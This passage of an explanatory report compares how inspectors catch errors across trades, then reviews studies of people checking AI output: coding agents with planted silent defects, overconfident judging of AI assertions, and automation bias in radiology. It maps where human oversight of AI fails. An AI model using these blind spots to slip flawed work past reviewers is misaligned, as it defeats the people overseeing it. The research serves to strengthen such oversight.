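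These percentages are shares of the variation between radiologists, so they don't measure how radiologists compare with cases. The data include only one radiologist's decision on each X-ray, so the researchers can't tell whether an error came from a hard case, bad luck or that radiologist's particular weakness. The percentages also depend on the model's assumptions. The finding that radiologists who diagnose more also miss more comes directly from the data, and it depends mainly on the near-random allocation of patients to radiologists. In support of this, the researchers found only small differences between the patients of radiologists who diagnose often and those of radiologists who rarely do, and the main results held at hospitals where the patients were most evenly balanced.

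Skill and caution are also connected. When misses are much worse than false alarms, a radiologist who struggles to tell patients who have the disease from those who don't has good reason to diagnose more of the uncertain cases. Chan and colleagues therefore warn that forcing everyone to diagnose at the same rate could make care worse. More skilled radiologists tended to be older, to read more chest X-rays, and to write shorter reports but spend longer on them, which suggests that part of their apparent skill is effort.

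### Matching faces

Passport officers compare a photo with a person or with another photo. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), officers compared photos with live people who presented identity cards. The officers accepted 14% of the fraudulent photos. They did no better than students in a second comparison or than the general population on a standard test.

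The officers did poorly on average, but some were very accurate. Length of experience and training didn't predict which ones. Other studies of the task found the same pattern. According to *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, university students misjudge whether two photos show the same person about 20% of the time. Some people get every pair right, while others do little better than guessing. The spread is similar among passport officers and forensic examiners, who compare faces for criminal investigations.

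The officers' scores ranged from near chance to perfect, which is about as wide a range as a test can show. The gap between the best and worst scores grows with the number of people tested, so it can't be used as a variance component. These reports also give no comparable figure for how much the photo pairs differ in difficulty. They show that the choice of officer can matter a great deal, but not that it matters more than the choice of photos.

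Fraudsters influence how hard it is to match a traveller to a passport photo. Modern passports are difficult to alter, and *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* describes the alternative of travelling on the passport of someone who looks similar. An officer's hardest cases are therefore hard because fraudsters chose similar faces. A test that pairs random strangers would overestimate how accurate officers are at the border.

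Checking the results of face recognition software is the closest of these jobs to overseeing AI. The software compares a passport applicant's photo with a database and lists the most similar faces, and an officer decides whether any of them is the applicant. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, people made errors on about half of these lists. Passport officers who did this work every day were no better than untrained students.

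These officers checked an average of 60 lists a day, or about 13,000 in a working year, so lack of practice can't explain their errors. Errors at this rate cut the accuracy of the whole system roughly in half. If the software alone were 90% accurate, for example, the software and officer together would be about 45% accurate. The software selects faces because they resemble the applicant, so the reviewer has to judge a set of lookalikes. This part of the task's design makes it hard for almost everyone.

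White and colleagues favour selecting officers over training them, because people differ widely and neither experience nor training accounts for the differences. The evidence for selection is better than the evidence against training. Time in a job isn't the same as good instruction, and an officer who accepts an impostor will rarely find out. Training courses are by far the most common response to errors in face comparison, but *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* found only one earlier published evaluation of a professional course, from the 1970s.

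### Inspecting software

In the 1990s, software firms tried to improve code inspections by changing the procedure, for example by using larger teams or holding several meetings. In *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (1997), Porter, Siy and colleagues asked whether procedure mattered as much as the people and the code. They ran an 18-month experiment on 88 inspections at Lucent Technologies, where developers were building a compiler for a telephone switching system.

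For each piece of code, the researchers randomly assigned a procedure and reviewers, who came mostly from a pool of 11 developers. Teams had one, two or four reviewers, and each inspection had one or two sessions. In some two-session inspections, the code's author repaired the first set of defects before the second session. The table below shows approximate shares of the variance in defects found, calculated from the researchers' published sums of squares.

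| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Procedure (team size, sessions, repair) | 2% |
| Size of the code | 16% |
| Function of the code | 12% |
| Presence of two particular reviewers | 18% |
| Unexplained | 52% |

The shares are approximate because Porter and colleagues calculated what each factor added after all the others, which leaves out overlap between factors. Even so, the procedure mattered far less than the code or the reviewers.

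The 18% for reviewers could be too high, because the researchers began with all 11 reviewers in the model and kept the two whose presence made the clearest difference, which tends to exaggerate their effect. It could also be too low, because any differences among the other nine are counted as unexplained variance. Random assignment makes it unlikely that these two kept getting code with more defects.

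The 28% for code is harder to interpret because it mixes how many defects the code contained with how hard they were to find. The researchers counted the defects found, but nobody knew how many each piece of code contained. A long piece of code may produce more findings just because it has more defects, even if reviewers miss a larger share of them. Code with the same function also tended to come from the same author and the same stage of the project. For instance, one author wrote 17 of the 19 pieces that managed the compiler's symbol table.

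Reviewers reading alone differed even on the same code, but pairs differed less. When two pairs inspected the same code, they usually found nearly the same number of defects. Random pairing puts some strong reviewers with weak ones, so a firm that always uses teams will see less of the difference between individuals.

Porter and colleagues concluded that firms should stop rearranging inspections and look for better ways of reading code. They also thought firms might gain by choosing the right reviewers, or by studying how the best ones work. Their result can be a useful warning against redesign, but it applies only to the changes they tried. Team size and the number of meetings affect who reads the code and when they meet, but not how much code a person has to understand at once.

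In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had fifty people, nearly all of them professional developers, review one small and two large changes to a text editor. The researchers had added defects to the changes, so unlike Porter and colleagues, they could calculate the share each reviewer found. On average, reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% of those in the large ones.

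The changes contained different defects, so Baum and colleagues also compared one type of defect across them. Code that moves a column might expect the old position first, while the line that calls it supplies the new position first. In the small change, which showed 31 lines, 76% of reviewers caught this swap. One of the large changes showed 490 lines and contained two such swaps. Of the 25 people who reviewed it as their first large change, 36% caught one swap and 32% caught the other, although 76% of them had caught the swap in the small change.

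Fatigue probably explains little of this drop, because detection was about the same when this change came last. Reviewers may have found it harder to keep track of so much code or put in less effort per line, but the experiment doesn't show which.

Reviewers also differed a lot. The share of defects they found in each large change had a standard deviation of about 22 or 23 percentage points. Each change had only nine or ten defects, so chance could account for a standard deviation of up to about 16 points. Subtracting the variance due to chance leaves a standard deviation of roughly 17 points for everything else, mostly differences between people.

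Suppose half of a firm's reviews are small and half are large, and reviewers' detection rates have a standard deviation of 17 points, which is a variance of 289. If the detection rate is 24 points higher in small reviews, as in the overall averages, size contributes a variance of 144, so differences between reviewers explain more of the variation. If the gap is 40 points, as it was for the swapped values, size contributes 400 and explains more than reviewers do. The same experiment can therefore support either conclusion, depending on which defects the firm cares about.

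The true spread between reviewers may be wider, because the people who dropped out had done worse on the small review than those who stayed. Ninety-two people submitted the small review, but only 50 finished all three.

Baum and colleagues measured working memory by having 45 of the reviewers remember letters while doing arithmetic. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the number of defects found that involve several places in the code, such as the swapped values. For defects visible in one place, the correlation was −0.01. For all defects together it was 0.05, so anyone looking only at the total would have concluded that working memory was irrelevant.

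The time people chose to spend was a better predictor, explaining 28% of the variance in the total number of defects they found. In the search experiment, more accurate students also kept looking for longer. Both results are ambiguous because careful reviewers take more time, but finding and describing defects also takes time.

The researchers also tested whether it helps to put related parts of a change next to each other. Reviewers found a median of 10.1 defects an hour with the orders that theory predicted would be better and 7.0 with the worse ones. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26), and the researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60 reviewers to detect an effect, so the question remains open. In Rahman and Codabux's *Breaking the Alphabet*, 66% of reviewers asked for a file order they could customise.

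### Control rooms

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants need to estimate how likely an operator is to make a mistake. Two well-known methods are THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, and HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique. Both start from the task. The analyst classifies the task, looks up a base error rate for that type, and adjusts it for conditions such as stress or time pressure.

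In HEART, each condition has a maximum multiplier m, and the analyst judges what proportion a of its full effect applies:

error probability = base rate × [(m − 1) × a + 1] × (the same term for each further condition)

Suppose a routine check has a base error rate of 2%. Time pressure could multiply that rate by up to 11, and the analyst thinks 40% of the effect applies. The multiplier is then (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5, which raises the error rate to 10%. An operator's inexperience could add another multiplier, because the method treats some characteristics of the person as conditions of the work.

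THERP gives each base rate a range as well as a central value. If the central value is 1% and the range extends by a factor of three either way, the error rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 3%. The range covers both differences between operators and the analyst's uncertainty about the rate, so its width doesn't measure how much operators differ.

These methods show that safety engineers find it practical to predict errors from tasks, but they are not independent evidence about the relative size of the task and person components. Their designers chose to have the task set the base rate and people only vary around it, and they based many of the values on expert judgement. A plant also has little choice about this design, because it needs an estimate that holds for whoever is on shift, and all its operators have passed demanding training.

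### Where people matter most

Choosing the right inspectors has the clearest effect when finding an error requires knowledge or ability that only some inspectors have. Detecting home-made bombs mostly requires knowledge, which training seems to provide. Checking faces appears to depend on an ability that years of work don't produce. Working memory plays a modest part in finding defects scattered across a program. When an error is hard to see because something covers it, better eyesight or more knowledge helps less, but a second camera angle may help every inspector.

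Experience does not reliably predict skill. It was associated with skill among radiologists and, when measured as training hours, among airport screeners, but not among passport officers. Feedback could explain the difference between screeners and officers, because the screeners' training program told them whether each answer was right. It explains the radiologists' result less well, because they may not learn that they missed a pneumonia if the patient returns to a different doctor. Radiologists who read more cases might also be more skilled because hospitals give more work to the people who do it well. None of these studies varied the feedback to test its effect.

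Inspectors in all these trades still differ after training and selection, but they also find many of the same cases hard. Several screeners can miss the same rotated gun, and several developers can miss the same swapped values in a long change. A second inspector therefore catches fewer of the remaining errors than if people missed things independently. Suppose two inspectors each miss 30% of errors. If their misses were independent, together they would miss 9%. But if half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and each inspector misses 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones, together they will miss about 15%, even if they never confer.

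Researchers could measure how much of this comes from the cases, the people and the combination of the two. Porter and colleagues put their data online, as did Baum and colleagues, who also recorded which reviewer found which defect. That is enough to estimate how much defects vary in difficulty and reviewers in skill. Separating a reviewer's lasting blind spots from one-off lapses would take a second round of reviews.

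## What separates success from failure when people check AI output?

Airport screeners and radiologists search raw material, such as bags and scans. A person reviewing an AI agent's work instead receives a finished product that usually looks right, and must decide whether to check it more closely. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traced how reviewers make this decision and where they go wrong.

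### An experiment with silent defects

Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent that wrote directly into their files. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it failed the automatic checks that everyone had to pass before finishing, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two it contained a silent defect that the checks did not catch. The researchers told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. After the first three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done.

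Each silent defect broke a less obvious requirement, and the right example would reveal it:

| Task | Silent defect | Example that reveals it | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges back-to-back classes | One class starts exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people who attend several classes | One member in two classes | 3 of 12 |
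| Find each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | Readings in the wrong order | 4 of 12 |
| Turn a waiting list into a queue | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats capitals as different when sorting | "HIIT" and "hiit" | 6 of 12 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

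One participant never started their last silent-defect task, which leaves 71 cases. Participants repaired the defect in 28 of them (39%). Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each case got:

| Stage | Cases that reached it | Why others stopped before it |
|---|---|---|
| Any check beyond the required ones | 65 | 6 relied on the required checks alone |
| A check aimed at the task's requirements | 40 | 23 involved only generic checks |
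| Evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 5 tested for a different problem |
| Recognition of the defect | 30 | 5 misread the evidence |
| Repair | 26 | 4 did not lead to a correct repair |

Participants made the other two repairs by a different route, such as reading and editing the code directly.

Generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code without saying what to look for, might not reveal that the billing code ignores refunds. A test with a cancelled charge addresses the requirements but also misses the defect. A test with a charge and an equal refund exposes it, because the balance should be zero but the code would still show the full charge.

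In 29 of the 43 failures, the reviewer had not tested any specific requirement. Most of these reviewers had done some checking but had not worked out what might be wrong. The exact counts depend on the researchers' judgement, and two coders agreed on only 75% of a sample of participants' messages and tests. Someone who reads code carefully without typing also leaves little evidence of it, so some of the "generic" cases may have involved more thought than was recorded.

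Reviewers rarely knew they had failed. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures (79%). Average confidence was only slightly higher when they repaired the defect, and seeing their results after the first three tasks hardly changed it. An employer therefore can't find the weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

Ratings of thoroughness were more informative. Sixteen people repaired one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they repaired. But they gave these ratings afterwards, and people who have just found a defect have good reason to think they checked thoroughly. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task when they resolved a defect and 5.8 when they didn't, but this difference is as ambiguous as it was in the earlier code review experiment.

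Within one session, the same people's repair rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They made extra checks about equally often in both rounds (92% and 91%), but in the second round more of the checks concerned the requirements. They also understood the results of their checks better. When they had evidence that revealed the defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. Everyone saw their first-round results before starting the second, so the experiment can't separate the effect of this feedback from the effect of practice.

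Dissanayake and colleagues also suggest that a visible failure makes people more alert for a short time. People repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This evidence is weak, as the researchers acknowledge, because the 11 cases came from six people. Also, if the alertness had simply worn off, the repair rate should have returned to about 39%, the rate for silent defects that came before a visible failure, but it fell to 9%.

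### How much depended on the task and how much on the programmer?

Repair rates ranged from 8% to 75% across the six tasks, a gap of 67 percentage points. They were 17% for people who called themselves beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, a gap of 40 points. The larger gap between tasks suggests, but doesn't establish, that the task mattered more.

But these ranges, like the spread of the passport officers' scores, are not variance components, and they compare six tasks with only three levels of skill. Each task had only 11 or 12 attempts, so even if all six had been equally hard, the best and worst results would typically have differed by about 35 points through luck. And 23 of the 36 people called themselves intermediate, so that group's average hides any differences among most of the participants.

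Comparing each person's two outcomes gives a better idea of how much people differed. The researchers don't report how many people repaired both defects, but their totals imply it. Sixteen of the 28 repairs came from people who repaired one defect and missed the other. The other 12 must have come from six people who repaired both. (The participant with only one outcome must have missed that defect, because otherwise an odd number of repairs would be left over.) That leaves 13 people who repaired neither. The table compares these counts with what one would expect on average under three assumptions about the 35 people with two outcomes:

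| | Repaired both | Repaired one | Repaired neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6 | 16 | 13 |
| Everyone has a 39% chance each time | 5.4 | 16.7 | 12.8 |
| Chances differ by skill level (17%, 39%, 57%) | 5.8 | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| Half the people have a 20% chance, half 60% | 7.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |

Two defects per person are too few to show how much the reviewers differ in skill. The result is close to what chance would produce if everyone were equally good, and just as close to what the reported differences in skill would produce. It is also compatible with half the reviewers being three times as good as the other half.

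The correlation between a person's two outcomes was about 0.1, with a rough 95% interval from −0.2 to 0.4. By a similar calculation, differences between tasks account for about 14% of the variance in outcomes, but the interval runs from almost nothing to more than half. The best guess is that the task mattered somewhat more than the person, but the opposite is also consistent with the data. Most of the variance comes from chance and from particular people doing well on particular tasks, and these two sources can't be separated when each person attempts a task only once.

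The results also provide little evidence about task complexity, which the researchers didn't vary systematically. The hardest defect to find merged back-to-back classes because a single comparison used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". People spent longer on that task than on the billing task, yet only one of 12 repaired the defect. Success depended on thinking of the right example. The researchers hadn't expected the tasks to differ so much, because the difference didn't show up in their pilot tests.

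### Judging a single line of code

Reviewers might do better with less to read, so some researchers have proposed that programmers review short AI-written assertions instead of whole programs. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result, such as that a list is in order. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested this with 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. For each of a series of short functions, the programmers judged whether an assertion described it correctly.

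The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. If rejecting an incorrect assertion counts as a hit, their hit rate was 49% and their false-alarm rate was 26%. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6, compared with 2.1 for Reviewer A in the first section, and a criterion (c) of about 0.3, which means they leaned towards accepting assertions. Their low sensitivity was a bigger problem than this leaning. With the same sensitivity and no leaning, they would still have caught only 62% of the incorrect assertions and wrongly rejected 38% of the correct ones.

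Results varied widely between functions. For a function that lists the elements two lists share, 92% of programmers recognised the correct assertion and only 10% spotted the incorrect one. For a function that matches brackets, the figures were 18% and 82%. These are extreme examples from a set of 26 functions, and each percentage is based on about 14 answers, so luck exaggerates the contrast. Still, a programmer who did badly on one of these functions might have been given the harder of its two assertions.

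Incorrect assertions were slightly more complex than correct ones on one standard measure, but the difference didn't explain why people misjudged them more often. The form of the assertion seemed to matter more. People were more accurate on assertions that contained a data type check or a simple numerical equality. When ten other programmers thought aloud, they often compared each part of an assertion with the function's description. This is easy when the parts correspond one to one, but harder when the error lies in how they combine.

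Plain-English explanations did not improve accuracy overall. Explanations that left out part of what the assertion required made people less accurate than complete explanations did, and more confident than no explanation did.

Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python, experience with assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy. Dissanayake and colleagues did find a link with skill in Python. The results may differ because Dissanayake and colleagues' participants had to invent their own tests, while Kaufman and Murali's only had to judge a line. Another possible reason is that most of Kaufman and Murali's participants had at least moderate skill. Both results depend on how accurately participants rated their own skill.

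### Expertise when the AI is wrong

Medical studies offer a clearer test of expertise, because researchers can plant wrong suggestions and compare readers with different amounts of training. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious breast X-rays looked on a standard scale. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each X-ray. Its suggestions were right for the first ten, which gave readers reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

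| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 57 points |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 37 points |

The most experienced radiologists did 26 points better than the least experienced when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but only 3 points better when it was right. The effect of experience therefore depends on whether the AI is right, and a hospital that tested its radiologists only with correct suggestions would wrongly conclude that experience hardly matters. Benk and Miller's claim that experts are just as susceptible as novices doesn't hold here, though even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

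Experience matters more for overall accuracy when the AI errs more often. With 30% of suggestions wrong, as in the last 40 X-rays, the most experienced readers would be about 10 points more accurate than the least experienced. If only 5% were wrong and readers behaved the same way, the gap would be about 4 points, even though experience would help just as much in catching each error.

Every radiologist saw AI suggestions throughout, so the study doesn't show how many of the 12 X-rays they would have misjudged without them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated, so the figures can't be applied directly to real systems.

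Experience may sometimes protect readers completely from being misled by AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as suspicious, inexperienced readers gave the all-clear in 63% of readings without AI but only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. But each group made only 30 such readings, so the result for the experts may partly reflect the few people who took part. These AI errors were also false alarms, and readers may find it easier to dismiss a mark than to notice something the AI has missed.

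Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors averaged 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

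Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have helped, but not enough. By the formula in the section on variance, the difference between the groups corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, or only 5% of the variance in scores. A difference of that size could still be serious for patients.

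How much an AI influences reviewers can also depend on the question they have to answer. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists classified breast images and chose treatment plans, sometimes with a wrong risk estimate from an AI. In 19% of the cases they classified correctly, they still followed the AI's wrong estimate when choosing the treatment plan. Better image-reading skills would not have prevented these errors, because the trainees had read the images correctly.

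### Who benefits from AI advice?

If a hospital could predict which radiologists benefit from AI, it could give the system only to them. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for such predictors among 140 radiologists, who estimated the probability of 15 conditions in chest X-rays with and without AI. AI's effect on each radiologist's average error ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a decrease of 1.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100, although some of that spread is noise.

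Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict which radiologists benefited from AI. Skill without AI did not either, though it can appear to when skill and benefit are measured on the same cases. A radiologist who has bad luck on a set of cases will look weak, and will then seem to improve when she reads the same cases with AI. When Yu and colleagues deliberately measured both on the same cases, each extra point of error without AI seemed to add about 0.3 points of benefit. When they measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another, they found no reliable link.

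The accuracy of the AI's prediction did matter, since radiologists gained less, or did worse, when the prediction was further from the truth. That accuracy depends on the case and the system, and the radiologist can't see it in advance.

Other researchers have found that less experienced readers gain more from AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, describes several such studies, including one in which AI raised the detection rate of readers with less than five years' experience to about that of readers with ten or more. But many of the studies it compares had only one reader at a given level of experience. Yu and colleagues studied far more radiologists, so their result deserves more weight for chest X-rays, though it may not apply to other kinds of scan.

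### Ability alone and ability with AI

Someone who solves problems well alone may not be as good at working with AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, separated the two abilities while allowing for the difficulty of each question. They used data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics or moral reasoning. Most people answered three questions alone and then nine more with one of two chatbots. In the model, the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between a person's ability and the question's difficulty:

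chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Each person has one ability for working alone and another for working with AI, and each question has a separate difficulty in each situation. People therefore don't look more able just because they were given easier questions.

People differed much less in ability when they worked with AI, with a variance of 0.58 compared with 1.39 when they worked alone. On a question that an average person has a 50% chance of getting right, someone one standard deviation above average would have a 76% chance alone and a 68% chance with AI. This may be partly because the best people had little room to improve.

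People's ability alone and their ability with AI had a correlation of 0.34, or 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone, so the people who do best alone aren't always the ones who do best with AI. Riedl and Weidmann also scored people's messages for signs that they were considering what the chatbot knew. These scores had a correlation of 0.22 with the part of people's ability with AI that was unrelated to their ability alone, which means they explained only about 5% of the variance in that part.

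Riedl and Weidmann found no sign that some people gained unusually much from AI on hard questions and others on easy ones. They conclude more broadly that there are no idiosyncratic effects of particular people on particular questions, which their evidence doesn't establish. Each person answered a given question with AI only once, so the data can't separate a lasting strength on that question from luck. Each person also worked in only one subject, so the study can't show whether someone who works well with AI in physics also does so in moral reasoning.

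Answering questions with a chatbot is only partly review. Riedl and Weidmann's second dataset is closer to review, because people saw a fixed AI recommendation with an explanation and decided whether to accept it. It covers 1,621 people judging the tone of reviews or answering logic questions. On every question the AI got wrong, people with AI advice did worse than people working alone.

People also differed in how strongly they followed the advice. On the model's scale, the standard deviation between people was 0.45 to 0.73 for deference to the advice and 0.73 to 0.90 for overall judgement. A reviewer's accuracy therefore depends on how much they tend to trust the AI as well as on their skill, so the best reviewer for one system may not be the best for another.

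Suppose a trusting reviewer is correct on 90% of items when the AI is right and 30% when it is wrong, while a sceptical reviewer is correct on 80% when the AI is right and 60% when it is wrong. The trusting reviewer is more accurate overall if the AI is right 90% of the time (84% against 78%), but the sceptic is more accurate if the AI is right 60% of the time (72% against 66%). If the employer mainly wants to catch the AI's errors, the sceptic is better in both cases.

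### Complexity and the effort of checking

In *When in Doubt!*, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024) varied task complexity directly. They had 256 people work in pairs to choose the best of ten travel routes, with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Each pair had to consider either four or eight constraints, such as fare and travel time. Some pairs saw exact values, while others saw ranges or probabilities for things like traffic.

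Pairs were less accurate when the task was more complex or more uncertain. They also disagreed with the AI more often, which goes against the idea that complexity simply makes people defer. AI advice improved their decisions most on the complex tasks, which Salimzadeh and Gadiraju attribute to pairs combining the advice with their own judgement. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, pairs also decided faster when there were more constraints, perhaps because they worked more efficiently or gave up comparing everything.

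The experiment shows that complexity can lower accuracy even when people have AI advice. But it raised complexity in only one way, by doubling the number of constraints, and each pair worked under only one set of conditions. Comparing the conditions therefore doesn't show how large the effect of complexity is relative to lasting differences between people.

Complexity can also weaken the benefit of a better interface. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a dashboard of charts or a chatbot for looking up factory data. The chatbot reduced mental workload and saved time on simpler tasks, but these advantages shrank as tasks became more complex. Neither interface consistently made people more accurate. People's ratings of how well they understood data didn't reliably predict which interface suited them.

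Checking AI output takes extra effort. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI help increased the workload of people trying to understand code. The researchers argue that this happened because people still had to understand the code themselves while also comparing the AI's account with their own. People with more knowledge of the programming language read code more efficiently without AI, but the researchers did not detect a smaller increase in workload from AI for them.

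A software practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said they had to go through results "line by line" because they were accountable for them. *When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) links the burden of verifying code from AI assistants to stress and fatigue.

### Do people get better at supervising agents?

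People change how they work with AI tools as they use them for longer. Experienced Claude Code users, for example, moved from approving each step to interrupting. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers at two points in time, and participants described a shift from writing code to supervising it. Verification became a larger share of their work, but they did not report reviewing more code.

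These changes could be good or bad for oversight. An experienced user may have learned which actions are safe to ignore or may have grown used to the agent being right, and approval rates alone can't show which.

Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment is a more direct test, because the researchers knew which code was defective. People who often handed multi-step work to AI agents were no more thorough than other participants and repaired no more of the silent defects. The study had only 36 people, so it could have missed a moderate advantage. But Python skill did predict repairs in the same group, which suggests that knowing the work helps reviewers more than being used to the agent.

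## If tasks explain most of the variance, is redesign the better remedy?

If scores differ mainly because some tasks are harder than others, replacing a reviewer should change little, because the new one will struggle with the same tasks. Redesigning the task should help everyone who does it, including future hires.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming made a similar argument about work in general. Olsen describes the demonstration he used to teach it, in which blindfolded "workers" dip paddles into a bin of red and white beads, and red beads count as defects. If a fifth of the beads are red and each paddle holds fifty, workers will draw ten red beads on average, and the best and worst of six will typically differ by about seven, purely by luck. In *Lessons From the Red Bead Experiment with Dr. Deming*, Hunter quotes Deming's conclusion about real jobs: "it may be that 98% of performance comes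 from the system".

The 98% is a guess, and the demonstration can't support it, because Deming arranged things so that the workers had no influence. Everyone uses the same bin and the same kind of paddle, so the task component of the variance in bead counts is zero. The person component is also zero, which leaves only luck. Yet the bin causes every defect, and a bin of white beads would end them. Changing the system is clearly the right remedy here, even though the task explains none of the variance.

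The argument for redesign is right that an employer can't gain much by choosing among reviewers who barely differ in how many errors they catch. But the gain depends on how many percentage points separate the reviewers, which their share of the variance doesn't show. In the earlier hospital example, reviewers accounted for only 10% of the variance, yet their long-run scores had a standard deviation of 10 points. The available redesigns might also achieve less than selection, even where selection achieves little.

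### Cases that stay hard

The hospital's task component measures how much the files differ from one another under one way of working. Some of those differences may arise because the display or time limit suits some files badly. But many come from the patients, and the hospital can't control how subtle a patient's bleed is. Everyone in the silent-defect experiment used the same editor and coding agent, yet repair rates still ranged from 8% to 75%, and an employer can't choose which defects an agent introduces.

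*Continue or Restart?* (2026) offers a parallel from AI coding agents that tried to fix reported software problems. Repeated attempts at the same problem mostly ended the same way, and differences between problems accounted for at least 71% of the variance in outcomes. Problems that were hard under one framework (the software through which a model reads and edits files and runs commands) were also mostly hard under another, with a rank correlation of 0.67 across 7,102 problems.

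But the average success rate was 47% under one framework and 33% under the other. By a rough calculation, that 14-point gap accounts for only about 2% of the variance in whether a single attempt succeeds, yet agents using the better framework solved over 40% more problems. The gain came from the framework, even though the problems, which nobody could redesign, explained most of the variance.

### A design that never varies

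In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), the geneticist Richard Lewontin made the general objection to choosing a remedy according to which cause explains the most variance. He was writing about heritability, the share of the variance in a trait that comes from genetic differences. He argued that a trait could have a heritability of 100% and still change completely in a new environment, contrary to some scientists' claim that a highly heritable trait must be hard to change. If they were right, he pointed out, nobody could treat an inherited disorder of metabolism.

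An analysis of variance measures only the differences that exist in the population studied. Suppose a firm gives every reviewer 30 seconds per item, and they catch 50% of errors but would catch 75% with a minute. The time limit causes half of all the misses but contributes nothing to the variance, because it is the same for everyone. A redesign that adds 10 points to every score would raise the average without changing any variance component.

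The economist Arthur Goldberger ridiculed the mistake with an example that Manski (2010) develops in *Genes, Eyeglasses, and Social Policy*. If nobody owns glasses, genes may account for all the variation in how well people see, but handing out glasses would still help. Manski also cites the economists Cain and Watts, who in 1970 criticised a famous report on American schools. The report had judged school resources by how much variance in achievement they explained, but Cain and Watts wanted to know how much achievement would change if a school had more resources.

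A factor that varies can also explain little of the variance and still cause most of the harm. Marmot reports in *Economic and social determinants of disease* that age, smoking and job grade together explained only 7% of the variance between individual British civil servants in deaths from lung cancer. Most smokers don't die of lung cancer, so smoking is a poor predictor of who will. But 95% of the deaths were among smokers. If everyone had smoked the same amount, smoking would have explained none of the variance.

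An organisation that uses only one review procedure could likewise miss that procedure's effect. *Multilevel models* describes a study in which 14 professional teams measured how long people took to complete the same tasks on the same car-rental website. Each team recruited its own participants and ran its own sessions. After allowing for whether a moderator was present, differences between teams accounted for about twice as much variance as differences between individual participants. Some of the difference between teams may reflect whom they recruited. A team looking only at its own data would have seen none of this variation, because its procedure didn't vary.

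Lewontin argued that researchers should instead measure what he called the norm of reaction, a record of how each genotype turns out in each environment. For review work, it would give each reviewer's detection rate under each design. Suppose a firm uses its old display for 80% of files and a new one for the rest:

| Reviewer | Old display | New display | Average at present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 60% | 60% |
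| Ben | 60% | 80% | 64% |

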